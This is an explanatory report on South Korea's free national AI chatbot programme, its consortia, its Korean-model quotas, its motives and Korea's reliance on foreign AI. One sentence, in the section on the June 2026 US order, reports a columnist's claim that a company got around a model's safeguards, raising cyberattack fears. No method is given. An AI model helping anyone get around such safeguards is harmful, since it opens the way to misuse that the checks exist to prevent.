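# Why South Korea is building its free national AI chatbot on Korean models

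## What is AI for All?

AI for All is a South Korean government programme that will give everyone in the country free, unlimited use of a general AI chatbot and an AI assistant for public services. Its Korean name is *Modu-ui AI*, which some English reports translate as "AI for Everyone". SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each lead a consortium that will run one version of the service, and the government requires all three to rely largely on AI models from Korean developers. The services are scheduled to open to the public on 15 December 2026. Only a limited group of testers has used them so far, and most of the available information still describes plans.

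The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of the programme, under Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister. President Lee Jae Myung made the programme a core pledge, but two weeks before the launch he cast doubt on the "free" part.

### What the government has promised

AI for All offers a chatbot and an AI agent. The chatbot should do what ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do: answer everyday questions, search for information and help write documents. The agent should carry out tasks such as bookings or applications. According to 안 (2026), *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*, which reported on the ministry's July briefing for applicants, this public-service agent should find the services a person needs, alert them in advance, check whether they qualify and file the application. Each operator must also propose specialised agents that draw on its own strengths, such as health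 or shopping.

The promise of free and unlimited use covers the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent. Asiae's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* notes that foreign companies, by contrast, steer people towards a subscription once they pass a certain amount of use. However, officials at the July briefing said that the Korean operators may run advertising or charge fees on specialised and advanced functions. How generous the programme feels will therefore depend a good deal on which functions the operators keep free.

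Bae told a fiscal strategy meeting on 13 July that people should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, according to *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수* (정, 2026). In the same speech, Bae promised the chatbot and the public-service agent by the end of 2026, and personal agents for the whole population from 2027.

It is less clear than it was in July how much of the public-service agent will work at launch. By late November, the plan was to start with the chatbot and connect specialised agents from 2027, according to *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). The 2027 additions include an agent for booking KTX high-speed trains and one that guides people to public benefits. The benefits agent sounds much like what the ministry had promised for December. On 1 December, Bae told the Cabinet that the services would include agent functions alongside the chatbot,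 but that the finished form might not arrive until the end of 2027. Most likely, a good chatbot will launch with a few public services attached, and a fuller agent will follow a year later.

### The technology underneath

Each of these services runs on one or more foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that companies can use to build chatbots and many other products. A foundation model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. SK Telecom's main model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters.

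Once a model has been trained, running it to answer users is called inference, and this continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Models process text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and developers measure and price AI use by the token. Every token in an answer takes computation to produce, so a long answer costs more than a short one. An agent that reads a benefits rule, checks a person's details against it and fills in a form will usually use far more tokens than a chatbot that explains the rule. Promising unlimited use is therefore a bigger commitment for an AI service than for an ordinary website, where one more visitor costs almost nothing.

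Most of this computation, in both training and inference, happens on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. AI for All uses B200 GPUs from the American company Nvidia, and the government is supplying the operators with up to 512 of them this year. Asked at the July briefing whether that was enough, a ministry official said it was, more or less, because the operators would build services on existing models, which takes fewer chips than developing a model. That answer concerned building the chatbot and linking some public functions to it, which is a different load from serving a whole country without limits.

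Developers also differ in how they let others use a model. Some keep the trained parameters on their own servers and sell access, so they can raise the price or cut a customer off. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and these developers have no practical way to recall the copies.

AI for All funds services. A separate government contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, funds the training of Korean models. The contest began in 2025, and SK Telecom developed A.X K2 as part of it.

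### The ministry, its agency and the three consortia

The ministry chose the operators and sets the rules. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public body that works for the ministry, manages the programme day to day and is discussing privacy protection and AI safeguards with the consortia. The operators build and run the services and hold users' data. Ministry officials said in July that the operators are responsible for leaks and errors, although the government intends to watch closely how they use the data. Each operator must launch a distinct AI for All service rather than just add a few functions to an existing app, but it may then connect the new service to its existing products.

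All three operators must meet two quotas. At least half of an operator's model use must come from Korean models that pass the ministry's test of independence, and at least 30 percent must come from other companies' Korean models. The operators have used quite different ways to reach people.

SK Telecom, a mobile carrier, will let people use its service by calling or texting a designated number, without installing an app, which it hopes will suit older users. KT, another telecoms company, will offer its service through an app, the web, the Daum web portal and its internet television service, Genie TV. Kakao will put its service inside KakaoTalk, the messenger that 49 million people use, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*.

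The consortia are large, and many members are there to connect a particular service, such as that of a card company, map provider or hospital. The table shows the leading members and the models that Nam (2026) listed in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* when the ministry announced its choice.

| Leader | Name of service | Leader's own model | Models from other Korean companies | Leading partners |
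|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.dot All | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 (Upstage), Motif 3 (Motif Technologies), K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) | Liner, Tmap Mobility, Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Goodoc |
| KT | Ieum Cube | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Solar Pro 4 (Upstage), Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | Upstage, Motif Technologies, Daum, the chip designer Rebellions, Musinsa, Zigbang, the public educational broadcaster EBS |
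| Kakao | Toktok Baksa ("Dr Toktok") | Kanana | EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) | LG AI Research, LG Uplus, LG Electronics, LG CNS, the chip designer FuriosaAI, Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank |

The three services the public can choose from will use models from only six developers, as the fourth column shows. Three of those developers, Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research, supply all the outside models. Each belongs to one consortium and also supplies a rival one. LG AI Research is in Kakao's group, and its K-EXAONE appears in SK Telecom's service. Upstage and Motif are in KT's group and also supply SK Telecom.

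### From the July call to the December launch

The ministry opened its call for operators on 13 July 2026. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), on the government's English-language site, gave the timetable as of that day. A test version was due in late September, and the chatbot and public-service agent by the end of the year. Eight days later, at a briefing for applicants, officials conceded that the timetable was tight. They expected around ten applicants and gave 11 August as the application deadline.

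When applications closed on 18 August, six companies or consortia had applied: SK Telecom, KT, Kakao, the software company ESTsoft, and two firms that entered alone, MKD and Xenon. Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own foundation model, did not apply. It said it wanted to concentrate on its existing AI business. Nam adds that Naver reportedly saw too little return in a project with such a short schedule and an obligation to use other companies' models.

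On 28 August the ministry chose SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. At the applicants' request, it did not publish scores or rankings. It said only that the three winners had finished close together.

The three consortia presented their plans and showed videos of prototypes at a kickoff meeting in Seoul on 4 September. 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*, reported that SK Telecom and Kakao each want 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Kakao's chief executive spoke of 30 million by 2030. KT was more cautious and is considering an initial target of no more than 5 million, but it plans a system that can handle up to 20 million in 2027. These are the ambitions of companies that had just won a government contract, and SK Telecom and Kakao would have only about two weeks after the launch to reach their first target. Bae warned at the meeting that if the new services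 looked much like what the telecoms and platform companies already offered, people's first experience of them could be a serious disappointment.

By then the test planned for September was running late. At the kickoff, Kakao mentioned mid-October for its test and SK Telecom mentioned October, while KT was preparing internal checks for late September or early October and said its test might come later. In July officials had left open the possibility that an operator would admit the whole population from September, but the ministry and the consortia decided to keep the test closed to the general public so they could check security and stability first. The closed test began on 16 October, according to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026). Government officials had scheduled their first inspection of the services, also closed to the public, for the same day. The test started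 only a few weeks late, but the launch date stayed in December, so the operators had about two months between the start of testing and the launch.

On 1 December Bae reported to the Cabinet that the services were nearly ready, and President Lee objected to making them free. Lee called a free service "not very desirable" and asked for a way to charge that would not burden anyone, according to 최 (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. Lee argued that people place little value on what they get for nothing, and that the companies have little reason to work hard if the state pays them a fixed sum. Lee suggested that people might pay and get the money back, or that the government might hand out coupons and let the operators compete for them.

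Lee also suggested a "data dividend", a reward for people who use the services heavily, arguing that their use makes the AI smarter. At the same meeting, Bae focused instead on the quality of the free service. *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026) quotes the minister as saying that another free chatbot like the existing ones would have no merit, and that the attraction was getting something close to a paid service for free.

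The ministry confirmed the launch the next day. 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, reported that all three services will open together on 15 December under the joint brand AI for All, and that each will show that brand on screen next to its own name. The article does not mention a price, refunds or coupons. Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* still described the aim as free access. Free use therefore remains the design the ministry announced and the operators built for, and a free launch looks by far the most likely outcome because so little time is left to set up payments and refunds. It is less certain than it was in November that the services will stay free through 2027.

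## Is reducing foreign dependence the real aim, or one aim among several?

Reducing dependence on foreign AI is one of four aims behind AI for All, and officials have stated it many times. They also want equal access to AI, better public services and a larger Korean AI industry. Industrial growth explains the most about how the programme works, and the government expects to become less dependent largely by building up that industry. President Lee objected to the programme's price in December, but not to its use of Korean models.

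### What officials said they wanted

When the government opened the call for operators in July, it named two aims: to reduce reliance on foreign AI services and to narrow the digital divide. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's website, gives both aims and notes that global technology companies can raise their fees or end a service whenever they choose.

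A day later, 장 (2026), in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, reported that the science ministry and NIPA wanted to narrow the gaps in people's access to AI and in their ability to use it, and to make services built on Korean models more competitive. The website also lists access as an aim, but pairs it with independence from foreign services. 장 then names, in the reporter's own words, two worries behind the programme: reliance on foreign AI services, and the roughly one-third of Koreans who do not use AI.

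Those worries call for different remedies. People who have never used a chatbot need a simple, free one, and it hardly matters who trained the model. Daily ChatGPT users already have access. Switching them to a Korean service removes the limits on free use, but otherwise helps only if foreign dependence is itself a problem or Korean companies need the customers.

Minister Bae said at a press conference on 20 July that Korea would have to offer something even better to draw people away from foreign services they already pay for. The news agency AFP reported the remark in *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026), published by The Express Tribune.

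Bae's answer to that problem was public services. The minister said the first priority was to connect agents that could do things foreign platforms cannot. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) gives examples beyond benefit applications, such as using the chatbot to request a resident registration certificate, book a public facility or get a scholarship recommendation. The chatbot would work with "Citizen Secretary", an existing service of the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. All this requires access to government systems, which the state controls and a foreign company would struggle to get, but it does not obviously require a Korean model.

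The strongest official statements about dependence come from the same two days in July, and they are mostly about Korean AI in general. Bae warned that without its own AI capability, Korea could one day come under the control of foreign AI (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*). The minister expected states to control the most advanced models almost as they control nuclear weapons, and asked whether people could keep using a service that suddenly stopped or whose price rose 20 or 100 times. These were arguments for training Korean foundation models. Bae linked them to AI for All only at the end, by calling the Korean models, the public chatbot and AI for robots parts of one connected strategy.

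Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, made the connection more directly on Facebook the next day. 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*, quotes him as writing that a country that leaves its whole AI base to others is helpless when supply stops, prices rise or the other side changes its policy. 최 summed this up as securing "AI sovereignty". Sovereign AI generally means AI that a country can build and keep running without another country's permission, although people disagree on whether this must include the chips, models, data or all three.

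Kim's post also argued that the market would not produce a Korean AI industry on its own, because no company would move first. Kim said the state should help companies past that obstacle and then withdraw, leaving them to make and sell AI. Kim described an independent AI base as the foundation for a market. In the passage AFP quoted, Kim said free Korean services would draw people to Korean platforms, where demand and data would build up until the market could grow without help. On this view, sovereignty and industrial growth are hard to separate, because Korea can rely on its own models only if companies stay in business to maintain them.

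In these statements, "independence" can mean independence from government support rather than from foreign AI. On 8 September, Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, called AI for All the first step towards long-term independence. *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* (안, 2026) reported that he was answering a question about whether the industry could survive without government support. His answer had little to do with whether Koreans still used ChatGPT. He expected people's use of AI assistants to produce data, which developers would use to improve their models. Better services would attract more users, and some would eventually pay. The state could then reduce its support, and the companies could repeat the process abroad.

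### How reporters and analysts described the motive

Much of the foreign coverage in late August and early September presented AI for All as a question of access. According to Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, the Wall Street Journal called it the first major state-led effort to treat generative AI as a public utility. An opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar compared AI access under the programme to national infrastructure, and Luis Felipe Gutman, a venture capitalist, compared it to water and electricity.

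These comparisons came from journalists and investors, though Korean officials had encouraged them. Bae had compared AI with the alphabet, and according to Han, officials also warned that unequal access could widen economic and social divides. In South Korea, by contrast, people had mostly discussed the programme's technology, its cost and what it would do for the domestic industry.

Han also quotes Pranab Baruah, a technology policy expert who called AI for All "essentially an industrial policy". Baruah pointed to the share of model use that operators must give to Korean developers. His argument is a better guide to the motive than the comparison with water, because it rests on what the government requires companies to do. The access aim can still be real, since a state can want everyone to have a service and also want its own companies to supply it.

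The clearest statement that Korea wants to depend less on both American and Chinese AI is in TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026), which describes the programme as part of an effort to do this and to strengthen the domestic AI industry. The article adds that the government is steering consumers towards Korean products by making premium-level services free. The reporter quotes no official on either point, although both fit what Bae and Kim had said in July.

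Writing for MLex, a news service that covers regulation, Yoo (2026) summarised the government's hopes in *South Korea pushes 'AI for All' project*. These included free and powerful AI for the public, less reliance on "foreign technology", a stronger domestic industry, and a chance for Korean companies to test their chips and develop models for local needs. The wording is again the reporter's. The mention of chips suggests an industrial aim, because testing them would greatly help Korean chip designers trying to win their first large customers but would not directly benefit the public.

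Yoo wrote on 4 September, the day of the kickoff meeting, where Bae's own remarks had a different emphasis. Bae said the "ultimate goal" was for Korean AI services to become a natural part of daily life. Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, also quotes the minister's hope of opening a new domestic market for businesses, and does not mention dependence. But in a separate report, 안 quoted Bae as telling the meeting that AI for All would fail unless it was clearly different from foreign services. Bae also wanted the programme to be the start of an "AI basic society", in which anyone could use AI.

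Bae described foreign AI as a danger to the country in July and as a competitor in September. The audience probably explains much of the difference. At the July press conference, Bae was defending a national strategy. At the September kickoff, Bae was urging three groups of companies to build something people would choose.

### Lee's San Francisco AI Declaration

Henry Haggard's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), written for the Korea Economic Institute of America, gives the broadest account of the motive. It describes AI for All as Seoul's most ambitious industrial policy bet in a generation and compares it with earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. Haggard argues that if the programme works, Korea will join the few countries "in control of their AI destiny". Both judgements are Haggard's own, but they draw on a programme that President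 Lee set out at an AI summit in San Francisco in July.

Lee wants Korea to be the third AI power, behind only the United States and China. Haggard describes the plan as having three parts: Korea would use its strength in memory chips to become irreplaceable in the AI supply chain, adopt AI faster and more widely than any other country so that it becomes a place to test the technology, and spread the benefits of AI. Lee said in what he called the San Francisco AI Declaration that Korea would show the world how to bring AI into industry and daily life while keeping to human-centred values. AI for All belongs mainly to the parts of the plan concerned with wide adoption and shared benefits.

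Lee's approach looks more like an attempt to make Korea and the United States depend on each other than a plan to cut Korea off from American technology. At the same summit, the presidential office announced partnerships between American and Korean firms to supply and produce chips, worth a combined 950 billion dollars over five years. Korea would still need American technology, but American companies would also need Korean memory chips, and Korean models would give the country a fallback. Having a working fallback is a much more modest goal than self-sufficiency, and a free chatbot could plausibly help achieve it.

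### Who says "China" and who says "foreign"

Most official statements about AI for All refer only to "foreign" AI or AI from "abroad". The government's website and Yoo's summary of the government's hopes both do this. The Express Tribune's AFP story also refers to "foreign platforms", and the only foreign product it names is ChatGPT, which is American.

On 20 July, Bae did name both countries, saying that many Koreans use American AI services while Korean industry uses Chinese open-weight models. 서 reported the remark in connection with a Chinese proposal for an international AI alliance, which Bae was treating with caution. Bae said Korea still needed to discuss where it should stand between the two powers. The remark shows that the minister sees two kinds of dependence, but Bae was not explaining the purpose of AI for All.

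Kim also mentioned China, but as an example of a country that protects itself. 최 quotes Kim as saying that the United States and China each already treat their own AI base as a matter of security, and the implication was that Korea should do the same. For Kim and Han, the US-China contest was the background to a Korean drive for sovereignty aimed at "Big Tech".

The government therefore seems to want to rely less on both the United States and China. People who switch to AI for All will mostly be leaving American services, while China matters more for the technology inside the Korean product. Without rules on models, an operator could download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it to Korean and sell the result under a Korean name. Users would see a domestic service, but Korea would have gained little ability to train such a model itself. The ministry's test of independence is the part of the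 programme most relevant to that problem.

### What other governments do

장 compared AI for All with schemes in Britain, Singapore and India, each of which takes on a smaller part of what Korea is attempting. Britain's GOV.UK Chat uses official government information to answer questions about benefits, pensions, housing and job training. Singapore's Pair helps civil servants with research, drafting and ideas, and is mainly meant for productivity and security within government. Neither GOV.UK Chat nor Pair offers the public a general chatbot for everyday life.

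India's help goes to developers. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, offers start-ups and research institutes discounts of up to 40 percent on computing power, according to 장. 김 (2026) reported in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* that the mission had more than 45,000 GPUs available by June 2026. India also funds the training of Indian models, and had chosen 20 projects from 506 applications by August.

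One of them belongs to Soket AI, a company of about 20 people. Private investors had been reluctant to back it because they preferred applications built on existing models. The Indian government is providing $21 million of a $27 million investment, mostly as computing power, and can convert 60 percent of its support into shares. Soket faced the problem Kim Yong-beom described, that nobody wants to make the first large investment. Korea also pays for development, through the Independent AI Foundation Model project, and AI for All adds a large group of users.

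Many governments now want sovereign AI. 김 cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, of 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries in June 2026. Only 21 of them were training a model from scratch without foreign weights, although that was more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Canada announced in October that it would invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the model developer Cohere. 장 found Korea unusual because the state would support both building and running a general AI service for the whole population.

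### Which aims the design requires

A government that wanted only equal access could buy everyone a subscription to ChatGPT or Gemini, or hand out vouchers and let people choose. That would be quicker than choosing three consortia, supplying them with GPUs and giving them a few months to build new services. A large contract might also fix the price for several years, partly addressing the worry about sudden increases, but it would not protect Korea if the supplier's government cut off access.

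Kim's post contains something close to an official reply to this idea. Kim wrote that AI does not improve by itself once someone has bought it, and that a society has to build it together. This is a weak argument for giving people access, since ChatGPT subscribers get each improvement as OpenAI releases it, but a much better one for keeping the skills, data and revenue in Korea.

The main features of AI for All can be matched to the aims they serve most directly.

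| Feature | Aim it serves most directly |
|---|---|
| Free, unlimited use of the essential functions | Equal access |
| Agents connected to government systems | Better public services |
| A minimum share for other companies' Korean models | Industrial growth |
| State support that shrinks as operators find their own revenue | Industrial growth |
| No state support for an operator's use of foreign models | Industrial growth and sovereignty |
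| A test of whether a Korean model is independent | Sovereignty |

The minimum share for other companies' models is the hardest feature to explain as a way to widen access or improve public services. Users do not care whether KT's chatbot runs on KT's model or on Upstage's. The rule matters to developers such as Upstage and Motif Technologies, which have no telephone network or messenger of their own to reach the public. It also has some value for sovereignty, because a country is safer with several working models than with one. But its immediate effect is to stop the operators from keeping all the demand for themselves.

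The requirement that models be developed independently suggests that the government also cares whether Korea could carry on without foreign developers. If it wanted only industrial growth, it could let Korean companies adapt foreign open-weight models and earn money from the services they built. That would be cheaper, and many governments accept it for their own AI projects. Industrial growth could also justify the requirement, since companies learn more by training a model than by adapting one, but the fear of losing access to foreign models makes the case much stronger.

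The aim of reducing foreign dependence would not have produced AI for All on its own. A government concerned only about losing access to foreign AI could maintain a few Korean models for ministries, the armed forces and banks, without providing a free chatbot for 51 million people. It would also want tighter limits on foreign technology than those of AI for All, which runs on Nvidia chips and lets operators use foreign models to a limited extent at their own expense.

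이승현, a former official on the government's digital platform committee who now works for the AI company Liner, told 장 that this mixture was a shrewd way to pursue sovereign AI. Foreign models can cover early weaknesses while Korean companies gain experience running a service for millions of people. Liner has since joined SK Telecom's consortium and so has a stake in the programme, but the argument is sound, because a fallback that nobody has tested at scale may not work when the country needs it.

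The scoring of the bids slightly weakens the case for the industrial reading, because contribution to the domestic AI industry was worth only 20 points out of 100. Service quality and stability were worth 30, and ease of use and plans for winning and keeping users were worth the remaining 50. However, every bidder had to meet the minimum shares for Korean models, so the scores compared companies that had already accepted them. Attracting users also serves every aim. If people ignore the new chatbots, the programme will not widen access or improve public services, and Korean developers will gain neither the experience nor the data that Kim and Ha expect.

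An industry source quoted by 장 agreed with the aim of teaching people to use AI, but doubted that new services were the best way to reach the whole population. The source said that putting Korean models into the portals and apps people already use might be cheaper and more effective. Kakao's plan to work inside KakaoTalk is similar. This approach would serve access and industry equally well, so the government could have pursued the same aims without launching a new national brand.

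The aims would conflict if the Korean models proved clearly worse than ChatGPT or Gemini. The government would then have to choose between letting operators use more foreign models to improve access and keeping the quotas to support Korean developers. It would probably keep the quotas, at least at first. So far the delays and doubts have concerned the public-service agent and free use, and the quotas remain in place.

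## Why does reliance on American and Chinese AI worry Korea?

Koreans who use a chatbot mostly use an American one, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut Korea off from the newest American models within days. Korean officials and commentators also worry about rising payments to foreign companies, the security of Chinese models and the values foreign models reflect. The risk of a cut-off is the most convincing worry, but it mainly threatens companies and public bodies that build AI into their work, while AI for All is a consumer service.

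### How much foreign AI Koreans use

About 23 million Koreans, or 44.5 percent of the population, use generative AI, according to the bidding documents for AI for All cited in The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026). The article also reports that ChatGPT had 23.45 million Korean users in April 2026, Gemini 8.45 million, and Claude, from the American developer Anthropic, 2.41 million. These figures do not quite match, since ChatGPT cannot have more users than all generative AI services combined.

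The two figures come from different years and measure different things. The 44.5 percent is from the science ministry's 2025 internet survey of 50,750 people aged three and over. DigitalToday reported that this is the share who had ever used generative AI, so The Next Web is wrong to describe them as regular users. The ChatGPT figure is for a single month in 2026. It fits the research firm WiseApp Retail's estimate of nearly 23 million ChatGPT users in February, according to AFP.

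The two counts probably differ mostly because more people began using generative AI between them. In the ministry's survey, the share of people who had used it rose by 11.2 percentage points in a year, and it very likely kept rising after that.

The trackers' figures also differ. WiseApp bases its estimates on a panel of smartphone users and counts everyone who opened an app at least once in the month. ZDNet Korea (2026) published WiseApp's latest ranking in *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개, 챗GPT 2470만 명보다 놀라운 건 사용시간 64% 폭증*. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports figures from a rival tracker, Mobile Index, which also counts phone apps but has much lower numbers for most of them.

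| App | WiseApp, September 2026 | Mobile Index, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.7 million | 18.8 million |
| Claude | 4.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Perplexity | 1.3 million | 0.6 million |
| A.dot (SK Telecom) | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

The trackers' counts of ChatGPT users differ by about 6 million, but both put it far ahead of any Korean app. In WiseApp's ranking, Gemini came second with 9.87 million users. The only Korean services in the top ten, A.dot and Wrtn, together had about 3 percent of the ten apps' combined users. Mobile Index found that A.dot had lost 42.5 percent of its users in a year.

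Estimates for generative AI as a whole vary even more. Son reported that 38.9 percent of people in another official survey for 2025 had used it. Microsoft put the share at 40.6 percent in June 2026 (조, 2026, *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*). WiseApp counted 30.75 million people across the ten largest apps in September, or about 60 percent of smartphone users. The advertising company Incross found the highest figure, eight in ten, in a survey of 2,000 people aged 15 to 69 (홍, 2026, *국민 10명 중 8명 AI 쓴다...유료 결제는 4명 중 1명꼴*). Leaving out young children and the very old raises the result, as does counting people who have tried AI only once. Somewhat more than half of Koreans probably now use generative AI at least occasionally.

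The number of people who pay is also unclear. The ministry's survey for 2025 gave a subscription rate of 7.9 percent. If that is a share of the 23 million users rather than of the whole population, about 1.8 million people pay, which is the number The Next Web reports. That would leave about 21 million, the number of free chatbot users Kim and Han say the government is targeting with AI for All.

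More recent surveys suggest that many more people pay. 홍 reported that about one person in four did. 안 and 최 (2026) reported in *소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다* that 42 percent of 802 adults polled online in October used a paid version. Only 7 percent of that poll's panel had never used AI, so its figure is probably well above the national rate. The number of subscribers has almost certainly grown since 2025, though nobody can say by how much.

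There is far less information about Chinese AI. In a companion article on the same poll, *챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'* (2026), 안 and 최 reported that 5 percent of respondents used DeepSeek or another Chinese model, compared with 61 percent for ChatGPT and 59 percent for Gemini. The poll would miss most of the industrial use of Chinese open-weight models that Bae mentioned in July, because customers usually cannot tell which model a Korean company's chatbot uses. Such use may well be heavy, but there is little evidence of it beyond Bae's remark.

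Heavy use does not always mean dependence. Someone who looks up recipes on ChatGPT could move to another chatbot in a minute. Searching for information was the most common use in the October poll, at 60 percent. A company that has built a model into its customer service or software may need months to replace it. The 45 percent of poll respondents who called their reliance on AI at work fairly or very high would notice a cut-off much more than casual users would.

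### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for companies' cybersecurity work. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The US government cited national security.

Anthropic immediately shut off both models abroad, according to *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유* (심, 2026). Korea, an American ally, got no exemption. 심 described the order as the first time the United States had extended its technology controls from chips and equipment to AI models.

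In *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들*, a column in the weekly Hankyoreh 21, professor Lee Kwang-suk (2026) wrote that a company connected to Anthropic's service had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that American officials feared China or others could use the same method for cyberattacks.

Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but on different terms for the two models. On 9 July, 최 (2026), who runs a Korean AI company, wrote in *폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'…'소버린 AI'가 답이다* that Fable 5 was available again but Mythos 5 was still mainly limited to trusted institutions.

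The direct damage was probably small. The two models Koreans lost were only three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on them. Koreans kept ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Korean commentators focused on the shock to national policy rather than on losses at particular companies.

Lee Seung-hyun (2026) makes the fullest Korean argument from the episode in his column *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*. If Korea's key industries and government networks had been running on these models, he argues, one decision by another government would have stopped them for almost three weeks.

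Lee Seung-hyun signed the column as an adjunct professor at Gachon University. He appears to be the 이승현 whom 장 described in July as working for Liner, a member of SK Telecom's consortium. 장 had called 이승현 Liner's "AI evangelist" in a June article, *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* (2026). If they are the same person, his figures need more checking than a neutral academic's would.

Bae argued that a country without its own AI must depend on someone, as 심 reported on 20 June. This is nearly true by definition, and it applies equally to oil. The June order strengthened the argument by showing how the supplier's government behaves. The United States acted three days after the release and did not exempt an ally, even though the problem had nothing to do with Korea. It also relented fairly quickly, which suggests that short interruptions are a more realistic danger than a permanent ban.

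Other events in 2026 suggested that Korea could lose access to new models from both countries. OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model while it ran further tests with American officials, although the White House said that developers did not need formal approval. 최 also cited a Reuters report that the Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI and were considering limits on foreign access to the companies' most advanced models.

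Lee Seung-hyun infers from recent American security advice that a user could receive worse AI and never know. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers. The agencies advised American developers to give suspicious accounts a weaker model without telling them. But that advice was about suspected copying, which is very different from secretly weakening the service of ordinary Korean customers.

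A commercial decision can also interrupt a service. According to Lee Seung-hyun, OpenAI could not meet demand for its GPT-6 Astra model in September and closed its $200 monthly plan to new subscribers for nearly three weeks. When it reopened the plan, subscribers got half as much use for the same price. The disruption was far milder than the price rises Bae had warned about in July, but it happened without any conflict between governments.

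Korean consumers do not seem to have become more cautious. Claude's Korean users rose from 2.41 million in April to 4.04 million in September, according to figures that appear to come from the same tracker. This makes sense for individuals, who can switch chatbots if one becomes unavailable. But the market is unlikely to provide a national fallback by itself, because people choose the model most useful to them and have no reason to pay for a spare one on the country's behalf.

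### Payments to foreign AI companies

Lee Seung-hyun's economic argument starts from Korea's trade figures for the first half of 2026. Korea exported a record $192.4 billion of semiconductors but ran a $6.44 billion deficit in knowledge services, which include software and intellectual property. That deficit was the largest since the second half of 2010. The deficit in software copyright, the category that includes fees for AI, was the largest ever.

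Nobody knows how much of this went to AI companies, because Korea does not count AI fees separately. Lee Seung-hyun acknowledges that the Bank of Korea considers the amount still small, though the bank says it is growing very fast. Even if AI accounted for the whole knowledge-services deficit, Korea would have earned about thirty times as much from its chip exports.

Lee Seung-hyun is worried about the future because chip sales rise and fall with the construction of data centres, while companies pay for tokens every time they use a model. AI agents now account for much of the growth in token use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents overtook people in token use in February. By September, agents' use had grown about 14 times and people's use 2.8 times, according to the column. Lee also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use could grow as much as 70 times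 by 2030.

When a Korean company replaces some of its employees' work with a foreign model, some of the money it spent on wages goes abroad as fees. Wages mostly return to the Korean economy through spending and taxes. In his view, attracting foreign data centres to Korea would not change this much, because the centres would add to the country's output but most of the income would go to the owner of the model.

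This last step relies on his claim that 70% of token revenue goes to the model and only 30% to chips, electricity and data centres. He gives no source for the split, and it is a misleading guide to how much a developer keeps. He writes elsewhere in the column that Anthropic made its first operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026, about $500 million on an adjusted basis. A company that kept 70% of its revenue would have been very profitable much earlier.

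On the most charitable reading, seven tenths is what a developer has left after paying to run the model. From that, it must pay researchers and train the next model, which takes more chips and electricity. Some of that money eventually returns to Korea, because Samsung and SK hynix sell the memory used with those chips. Korea would still lose income by buying all its AI abroad, but less than the claim implies.

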